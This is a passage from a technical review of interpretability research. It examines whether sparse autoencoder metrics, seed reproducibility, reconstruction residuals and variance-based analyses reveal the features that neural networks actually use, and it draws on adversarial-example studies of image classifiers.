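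In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues measured how far explained variance and feature recovery can diverge. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated these as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct average number active at once (20). For each true feature *f*, they found the most similar latent direction *d*:

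recovery(*f*) = maximum over *j* of cos(*f*, *d*ⱼ)

The four designs differ in how they keep most latents at zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for every input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of inputs, so one input can have more active latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries so that a small part of the dictionary can also reconstruct the input.

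In one version of the test, every feature was on equally often. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 67% but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. Only 3 of those features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the other version, some features were far more frequent than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. The most common features were active for about one input in 16 and the rarest for about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

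The uneven frequencies account for much of this gap. If the features in this setting are ranked from most to least common, the top fraction *t* contributes about 1 − 10^(−4.3*t*) of the variance. A dictionary that captured the most common eighth of the features perfectly and ignored the rest would therefore explain about 71% of the variance. The most common 7–9% contribute only 50–59%, so some of the variance that the three weaker designs explained probably came from latents that match no single feature well.

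Uneven frequencies can't explain the failure when all features were equally common. A large dictionary can evidently reconstruct well without the right directions, and a rough calculation shows how. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. If we subtract that part and repeat the process on the remainder, 20 steps leave about 0.88²⁰ of the squared length, which is less than a tenth. An SAE's encoder can't search this carefully, because it chooses all its latents in a single step.

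Independent features are a simplification. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with correlated features, using two sparsity settings for each design. A BatchTopK dictionary there explained 89% of the variance, but the average similarity between the true features and their closest latents was only 0.49. Still, ranking the eight dictionaries by explained variance gave nearly the same order as ranking them by that similarity, with only two neighbours swapped. So explained variance can sometimes help in choosing between dictionaries even when its level is a poor guide to how many features they have found. It didn't help in the uneven-frequency test, where TopK recovered about five times as many features as competing designs at the same explained variance.

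*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a similar result for the original SAE design, which penalises the sum of the latents' activity. Plascencia used 256 known features in 64 dimensions and counted a feature as found only if a separate latent matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of 200 trained SAEs found all the features. Neither did any of 3,300 more trained with a faster procedure, although a third of those had too few latents to succeed. Averaged over 20 starting points, the best setting found 4.6% of the features. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

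Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout, but this is not very impressive, because the SAEs with 256 latents had about 75 to 123 active at once on average. That many directions can usually reproduce any vector in 64 dimensions, whatever the directions are. Plascencia's result is therefore a warning about dense codes in particular, whereas Korznikov and colleagues found the same gap with only 20 active latents. Plascencia also notes theoretical arguments that sparse features like these can be recovered in principle, so the failure comes from this way of training SAEs.

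### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

For real language models, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with null models. Each null model was an SAE in which part of the dictionary stayed random:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps its random direction, and training can change only when the latent fires.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more.
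- With a frozen encoder, a random projection of the activations determines what each latent responds to, and training can change only its threshold and its direction.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries of 73,728 latents, and 500 million tokens of training text. The table compares the trained SAE with whichever frozen version came closest.

| Metric | Trained | Best frozen version | Which version |
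|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity without altering others. For example, copying latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

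These results are strong evidence that a high score doesn't show that a dictionary has found meaningful features. A dictionary could score 0.87 on description and 0.73 on causal editing even if every direction in it were close to random. On layer 19, causal editing scores hardly differed between dictionaries. A trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51, and all its frozen versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

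These results are weaker evidence that training adds nothing, because the table takes the best null model for each metric and none of the three does well on every metric. The frozen decoder that scored 0.69 on sparse probing explained only 57% of the variance and scored 0.55 on causal editing. Across the models, layers and designs tested with three seeds each, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. A team could therefore still tell a trained dictionary from a random one by reporting several metrics together, each with its null models.

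Two of the three "frozen" null models have a fully trained encoder, and description scores and sparse probing use only the encoder's output. Good scores for those two models may mean that the encoder learned sensible triggers and attached them to arbitrary directions. The null model with a frozen encoder is the stricter comparison for these two metrics, and it did worse. About 30% of its latents had description scores above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5, and its sparse probing accuracy was 0.64.

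The soft-frozen decoder also leaves room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that one of its directions has essentially no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to a random starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When they raised the required similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to a feature to about 0.3, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Those scores are still close enough to the trained SAE's to support the objection to the metrics.

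Both experiments test the metrics more directly than they test SAEs. TopK's near-perfect result on equally frequent features shows that an SAE can find the right features, but explained variance didn't reveal that the other designs had failed to do so. On real activations, the frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage in the artificial test doesn't carry over to real models. But that inference relies on the metrics their experiments discredit. If those metrics can't detect whether a dictionary has found the right features, similar scores are poor evidence that TopK failed to find them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and they recommend training the three null models alongside any new design.

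### Common concepts get latents first

The preference for frequent features had already appeared in a large language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token.

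Scaling Monosemanticity measured concept coverage by giving the model a phrase naming a concept, taking the five latents most active on its last token, and having Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. Claude could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary.

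They then looked at elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the training data. Elements that people often write about almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of latents that ever fire).

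About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working latents. The dictionary's threshold was therefore a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. It would also need more training text, if an SAE can learn a concept only after the concept has appeared a certain number of times.

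A rare concept may lack a latent because it appeared too rarely in the SAE's training data or because Claude represents it less distinctly. The result doesn't distinguish between these causes because the SAEs and Claude learned from very similar mixtures of text.

The reconstruction may still capture a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The 60% is the share of boroughs with a dedicated latent, and the dictionary may carry information about the others in combinations of latents. But 60% is probably too high an estimate for all concepts, since London boroughs have names and people write about them.

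The team thought it was probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the model's features, even in the one layer it studied. It estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE found the features that a network really uses, training it again from a different random starting point should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the latents of the two dictionaries to maximize their average cosine similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of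 at least 0.7 in each.

For an SAE with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for one with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap grew with longer training and shrank as dictionaries got larger.

SAEs of the original design were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, although TopK SAEs recovered the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test. Consistent SAEs are therefore not necessarily correct, since a design could learn the same wrong directions with every seed.

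Latents that appeared in more of the dictionaries had higher description scores on average. This is evidence that the scores track something real, since accidents of training would be less likely to recur. But the relationship was loose. One latent without a good match in the other dictionary responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87. Any single dictionary therefore leaves out some understandable features as well as some that are hard to understand.

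Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. If latents were independent draws from a fixed population of features, each equally easy to find, an overlap of 42% would imply a population of 32,768 / 0.42, or about 78,000 features. Frequent features are easier to find, which would make the true number higher. But the method also assumes that an unmatched latent represents a different feature. It could instead represent the same feature in a different way, in which case the estimate could be too high.

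Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for the second possibility. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared in the other dictionaries, again counting a similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if at most 5%.

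The unstable latents did not recur individually, but the space they spanned together did. This can happen because infinitely many pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface. Similarly, two SAEs can capture the same region of the activations but divide it along different axes. An unmatched latent would then describe differently something that both dictionaries contain, and counting it as an extra feature would inflate the estimated number of features.

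The unstable latents also mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still reduced explained variance and worsened the model's predictions much more. Stable latents also had better description scores, and their descriptions more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings. Substrings (fragments of words) appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones.

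These results make seed dependence less worrying for claims about a dictionary as a whole. It remains a problem for claims about individual latents, because each unstable latent is one choice of axis among many. To reduce seed dependence, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to recur, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance.

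Explained variance and loss recovered don't show whether a dictionary has learned reproducible latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was close to that of the full-data SAE at every size, but the latents took many more tokens to converge. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered was 0.993 with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million.

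| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, latents shared with the 500-million-token SAE | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Original (ReLU) design, latents shared with the 500-million-token SAE | 28% | 41% | 47% |

The criterion for a shared latent was the same as Paulo and Belrose's. A looser criterion, which required only that a latent have the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, matched 67% of the BatchTopK latents after 5 million tokens. But latents matched this way could have little in common. In one ReLU pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent's description mentioned cancer and other medical topics, while its partner's mentioned mathematical expressions and code. A shortage of data doesn't necessarily explain all of the low figures in the table, since Paulo and Belrose found that even two fully trained SAEs can share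 fewer than half of their latents.

Ghosh and colleagues also raised description scores while making the reconstruction worse. They chose training activations that were as far apart as possible instead of sampling them at random, and this favoured unusually large activations. Description scores were higher in 79% of comparisons across models, designs and amounts of data, but loss recovered was generally further from that of the full-data SAE, most visibly with small amounts of data. Choosing training data by description score alone would therefore have favoured dictionaries that captured less of the model's behaviour.

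### What the reconstruction leaves out

The residual, *e* = *h* − *ĥ*, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Researchers who trace a model's computation through latents have to include it as an unexplained term. If it consisted only of features that the dictionary was too small to hold, larger dictionaries would eventually remove it.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by asking how much of the residual a simple linear formula can predict from the original activations. They fitted a matrix *B* to make *Bh* as close as possible to *e*, and then split the residual in two:

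linear error = *Bh*

nonlinear error = *e* − *Bh*

The reasoning is that a missed feature leaves its direction in the residual, and a linear function of *h* can predict the strength of that direction. Linear error may therefore contain features that the dictionary has not yet learned. Nonlinear error is harder to explain this way. It could come from the SAE's mistakes, or from parts of the activations that are not sums of separate directions.

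On public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the residual. The size of the residual was more predictable than its direction, with 70–95% of the variance in size explained in most cases. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. The cosine similarity between *Bh* and *h* was only about 0.5, whereas it would be close to 1 if the formula were only scaling up SAE reconstructions that were slightly too small.

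To measure how much of the activations neither the dictionary nor the linear formula could account for, Engels and colleagues computed

nonlinear share = 1 − *R*²(*h*, *ĥ* + *Bh*),

where *R*² is the share of the variance in *h* that the sum reproduces. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, this share stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. Nearly all the improvement from larger dictionaries came from the linear error. As an invented example, suppose a dictionary explains 76% of the variance, with 12% in linear error and 12% in nonlinear error. If the pattern held, making the dictionary larger would move its explained variance towards 88% but never past it.

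The pattern is less clear in the other layers they examined, where the nonlinear share fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Allowing more latents to be active at once also reduced the nonlinear share. The ceiling is therefore an extrapolation for certain layers at a fixed sparsity and may not hold for SAEs in general. Their fitted curve also implies that some linear error would remain even in extremely large dictionaries.

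Engels and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of error differ. They took an SAE for which both were about the same size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of its target's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. Its latents also had description scores about five percentage points lower, averaged over 1,000 latents from each SAE, and the gap was similar for weak and strong activations. These differences fit the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. But they are small, so nonlinear error can't be dismissed as noise that yields no legible latents. Legible latents don't prove that the error contains real features either, because random networks also do well on description scores.

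The nonlinear error matters to the model's predictions. When the researchers added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and ran the model, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the error added, though linear error may have helped slightly more than expected. This suggests that leaving nonlinear error out of an explanation matters about as much as leaving out the same amount of linear error.

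Two attempts to shrink the nonlinear error had limited success. A slower and more thorough search for the best latents on each token cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5%, but almost none of the reduction was in the nonlinear error. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error, which suggests that some of it has identifiable sources there.

Training SAEs on text from a single domain can also shrink the residual. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical exam questions and research summaries, and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public collection of general-purpose SAEs for the same models. At matching sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance and recovered more of the loss. Their residual was smaller and less predictable by a linear formula, so nonlinear error made up a larger share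 of it. This would be expected if a general dictionary uses its latents for common patterns and leaves rarer medical ones in the linear error.

The example latents from O'Neill and colleagues show the same shift. The medical SAE had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, while the Gemma Scope examples included latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an". Exam questions are more uniform than general text, which probably makes them easier to reconstruct, so better medical features may not account for all of the gain.

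They conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their dictionary captures more of the variance in medical activations and leaves little behind that a linear formula can predict. However, Korznikov and colleagues' artificial dictionaries explained most of the variance while missing most of the features. A rare disease that appears in only a few questions would contribute almost nothing to the variance or to the linearly predictable remainder, whether or not the dictionary had a latent for it.

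## Why hard computations can leave weak or unreadable traces

Rare features contribute little to the variance of a network's activations, and the same can be true of features that are hard to compute. The network can still depend on both kinds.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature is the value of one digit. The hard feature is the parity of four others, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

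easy = *A*

hard = (*W* + *X* + *Y* + *Z*) mod 2

The other 27 digits are noise. Parity is hard because even someone who knows three of the four digits can only guess the answer. The network has a separate output for each feature, and after training both outputs were correct on every held-out input.

The team then measured how strongly each feature shows in the last hidden layer. They used linear regression to predict the layer's activations from the feature's value, and recorded the share of variance the regression explained on new inputs. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the results for neuroscientists.

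The network does use this weak trace. For each feature, the team took the difference between the activations predicted with the feature present and absent, then added multiples of it to the network's activations or subtracted them. Changes along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature for every test input, and affected its answers about the easy feature only when they were extremely large. Flipping the hard feature took smaller changes than flipping the easy one, as the variances would suggest. If both features are present half the time, the easy feature's tenfold larger variance means that its "present" and "absent" activations are about 3.2 times (√10) as far apart.

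### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

One cause is that networks tend to learn simple features first. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that a complex feature is worth learning only when there is enough data for its better predictions to outweigh its extra complexity. Lampinen and colleagues reversed the learning order in some networks by training them on the hard feature alone and adding the easy one later. This narrowed the gap between the two features, but the easy one still dominated.

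Another cause is that a network can build the same nonlinear function in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR, the parity of two binary digits, by working out "*X* or *Y*" and "not both", then checking that both hold. It can also work out "*X* but not *Y*" and "*Y* but not *X*", then check that either holds.

| *X*, *Y* | "*X* or *Y*", "not both" | "*X* but not *Y*", "*Y* but not *X*" | XOR |
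|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The "or" method gives the same intermediate values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the "but not" method gives the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each method loses information that the other keeps, so neither method's intermediate values can be calculated from the other's. A network that mixes such methods spreads the hard feature's variance over several dimensions, and a regression on the final answer captures only part of that variance.

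To allow for this, the team regressed the activations on every possible combination of the digits that determine the hard feature, which captures any function of those digits. This alone did not close the gap either. When the team also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead.

A feature's prevalence also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, the networks learned two easy and two hard features. One easy and one hard feature were each present in 50% of the examples, and the other two were each present in 10%. The rarer features explained less variance than equally difficult common ones, although the networks output all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features get more training updates and so develop earlier. Some of the difference is arithmetic, however. Even if the network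 represented a rare and a common feature equally strongly, the rare one would explain only 36% as much variance (0.1 × 0.9 against 0.5 × 0.5).

The bias towards easy features also appeared in transformers and image networks, but not in all of them. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout slightly favoured the hard feature. In one task, ResNet image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was the easiest property to learn and shape the slowest.

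These networks are tiny, and the experiment makes both features equally important by design. Fel and colleagues (2024), cited by Lampinen and colleagues, studied a larger image network and found that simpler features tended to matter more to its decisions, although complex ones still contributed. In a realistic network, a feature's low variance may therefore partly reflect low importance.

### Most of the variance, half of the function

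Suppose the easy feature explains 50% of the variance, the hard one explains 5%, and both answers matter equally. The features are independent, so together they explain 55%, and the easy one accounts for 50/55 of that, or 91%.

| Features the analysis keeps | Share of the variance that the two features explain | Easy answers correct | Hard answers correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 91% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
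| Hard only | 9% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An analysis that keeps only the easy feature captures most of the explainable variance but only half of what the network computes. Neither feature explains the remaining 45% of the total variance. Much of it can't affect the output, because a network with two outputs responds to only two dimensions of its last hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues point out that giving every dimension equal weight would therefore replace one bias with another.

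Principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify activations, finds the directions along which they vary most. When the team kept only the top two components of one network's activations, the network still output the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance. A plot of the top two shows two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, so the network appears to be doing something very simple.

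Regression has the same weakness when researchers use it to judge how much of a network they can explain, because it weights features by variance. Comparisons between networks can also mislead. By one standard measure, networks that computed only hard features were sometimes more similar to networks that computed easy features from the same digits than to other networks trained on the same hard task.

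Lampinen and colleagues expect SAEs to share this bias because they minimise squared error, although they didn't train any. A simple case shows how it could arise. Suppose a feature has strength *a* along a direction at right angles to all the others. The SAE then chooses the latent's activity *z* to minimise (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, and the solution is

*z* = *a* − λ/2, or 0 if *a* is less than λ/2.

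If the easy feature has strength 3.2 and the hard one has strength 1, any λ between 2 and 6.4 keeps the easy feature and discards the hard one, even if the dictionary contains exactly the right direction for it. A smaller λ would keep both but leave more latents active.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about reasoning. They model the activations as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a part that varies with the content and spreads over many directions. If each part has an average squared length of 1, the varying part covers 100 directions, and λ is 0.5, then the cue is well above the threshold of 0.25, and its latent keeps 56% of the cue's squared length. The varying part has a typical strength of only 0.1 in each direction, and by their theorem the SAE recovers at most 1.4% of it.

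They also tested real SAEs in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning from other text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each latent into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. For the rest, they used a language model to help find texts without reasoning that activated the latents, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No latent passed every test. The tests require a single latent to track reasoning however it is worded, so the results are evidence against calling any of these latents "the reasoning feature", but they don't rule out that many latents together represent reasoning.

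Variance can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few activation values are far larger than the rest. These values put 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers on a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so if it holds a share *w* of the variance,

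unexplained share of the other variance ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − *w*).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan recommend removing this direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. Doing so cut the error in the remaining variance by 34% for Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% for the other models they tested.

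Even so, variance is often a useful guide. The stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues identified mattered more to both reconstruction and prediction than the unstable ones.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

The hard feature leaves a weak trace, but a person can read it once they know where to look. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate a more extreme possibility with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step produces another encrypted number, which anyone with the key can decrypt to get the result the ordinary calculation would have given.

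A toy scheme for parity shows how this is possible. The scheme adds a separate secret random bit to each of *W*, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, modulo 2. Each masked digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the original was, so it reveals nothing about it. A computer can still add the four masked digits modulo 2, and anyone who knows the secret bits can add them to the result to recover the parity. This scheme only handles addition, but fully homomorphic encryption handles any calculation.

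The calculation is exact, but no probe or description could connect the masked digits to their meaning without the secret bits. A system may therefore compute systematically even when researchers find no readable features in it.

The example is much weaker evidence of what trained networks are likely to do. Cryptographers design these schemes to be unreadable, but networks are not ordinarily trained to be. Homomorphic encryption is also too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may push networks towards simpler representations. A network's last hidden layer also has to hold its answers in a form that the output can read with a weighted sum. Earlier layers don't have to, so hard-to-read computation is more plausible there.

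### Predictive patterns that people don't recognise

Research on image classifiers has tested more directly whether predictive features are legible. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes alter patterns that predict the correct label. Many researchers had previously regarded the errors as quirks of high-dimensional data or of limited training sets.

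They define a feature *f* as any function of the image *x*. With a label *y* of 1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change δ that an attacker could make:

useful: E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

robust: E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to classify images. For example, they made small changes to a photograph of a dog until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, then added it to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, this training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on the set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

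One version gave each image a random wrong label, while the other gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled as cats.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

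CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The fixed labels provide the stronger test, although the accuracy is lower, because a classifier that learned from the visible content would call every dog a cat and get every test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the tiny alterations.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that classifiers use any predictive pattern, whether or not people can recognise it. As long as classifiers rely on patterns people can't recognise, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. But people might understand a pattern they can't see if it were amplified. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found that non-robust features can be entangled with robust ones, and argued that non-robust features may be more interpretable than they appear.

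### What later work found

The main result held up when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. They also found that some attacks don't involve predictive patterns. They trained four more networks of the same design from different seeds and checked whether each successful attack also changed those networks' outputs. An attack that barely changed them probably exploited a quirk of the original network. Such attacks made up 64% of those with the smallest alterations tested, but only 0.2% of those with alterations eight times as large. Training on attacks designed not to affect the other networks gave only 11.3% accuracy with random labels, which is close to guessing.

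In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute whether the patterns should be called features. They built one set of images containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones, trained networks on each set with several methods, and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, training with labels on non-robust features reached 64.5% of the original accuracy. Contrastive learning, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, reached 7.4%. For robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. But a shortcut that a classifier trained with labels relies on is still part of the explanation of that classifier.

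Superposition offers a different explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that an attack slightly activates many features whose directions overlap with the target's, and that these small effects add up. The alteration would then look like noise because it mixes many unrelated features, each of which might be understandable on its own. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. They have less direct evidence from a real image network, where SAEs reconstructed activations better when the network had been trained this way. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition.

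The two explanations may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and found that training it against attacks made it drop exactly the weak ones. But Elimadi made the strong features 30 times as strong and defined the weak ones as non-robust, so the result shows how the two explanations could fit together but doesn't show that they do in real networks.

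### What each target rewards

Non-robust features predict the correct human label, so a researcher who selects features by how well they predict "cat" could select one and call it a cat detector. That name would hide the unfamiliar pattern the feature responds to, even though the score would be accurate.

Scores based on the model's output don't depend on labels, so they can detect features that label-based scores miss. In the network that computes parity, removing either feature reduces accuracy on one of the network's two answers to chance, so an output-based score would rank the features equally even though one has ten times the variance of the other.

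Braun and colleagues provide evidence from a real language model, GPT-2 small. Their SAEs trained to preserve the model's output needed an average of 27.5 active latents per token, compared with 69.4 for an ordinary SAE that did about the same damage to the model's predictions. They also found a direction that the ordinary SAE represented faithfully although it had little effect on the output. However, the output-trained SAEs changed activations in later layers much more than the ordinary SAE did, so the model may have reached its output in a different way. Adding a penalty for these changes largely fixed the problem but raised the average to 36.8 active latents per token.

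### Looking for weak features with probes

One could object that weak features aren't hidden. A linear probe trained on the parity of *W*, *X*, *Y* and *Z* would find it in the last hidden layer, because the network's output layer already computes the parity from there with a weighted sum. The probe would work even if the feature had low variance, as long as it stood out from the noise.

It is hard to know what to look for. Someone who knew only that the hard feature was the parity of four of the 32 digits would have 35,960 candidates to test, which is manageable. If it could be the parity of any set of digits, there would be more than four billion. For a language model, nobody has a list of candidates. Even with the right label, a search for the final answer could fail in earlier layers, because the network may hold only intermediate steps there.

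A probe can also find the wrong feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Intervening on a feature can confirm that it matters once someone has found it, but a strong intervention can mask the contribution of other features.

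Lampinen and colleagues recommend characterising a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts the known features explain. In the small network, this check would immediately show that the easy feature can't explain the parity answers. The check is much harder for systems with a wide range of behaviour, and testing on familiar inputs may not be enough. They cite Friedman and colleagues (2023), who simplified a transformer by keeping only the top principal components of some of its activations. The simplified model was accurate on familiar data but failed on harder tests.

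## Whether the readable features are the ones a model uses

In Lampinen and colleagues' small network, the easy and the hard feature were equally important by design. In an ordinary network, researchers have to find out which features matter by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. If the readable features had the largest effects, metrics that favour them would leave out little of importance. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and much of it depends on how researchers choose the features and change the activations.

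### Ablation and steering

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They define a metric *m* on the model's output, here log P("are") − log P("is"), and compute for each latent

effect = *m*(first input, with the latent set to its value on the second input) − *m*(first input).

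A large effect means the latent strongly influences the choice between "is" and "are". When researchers have only one input, they set the latent to zero instead.

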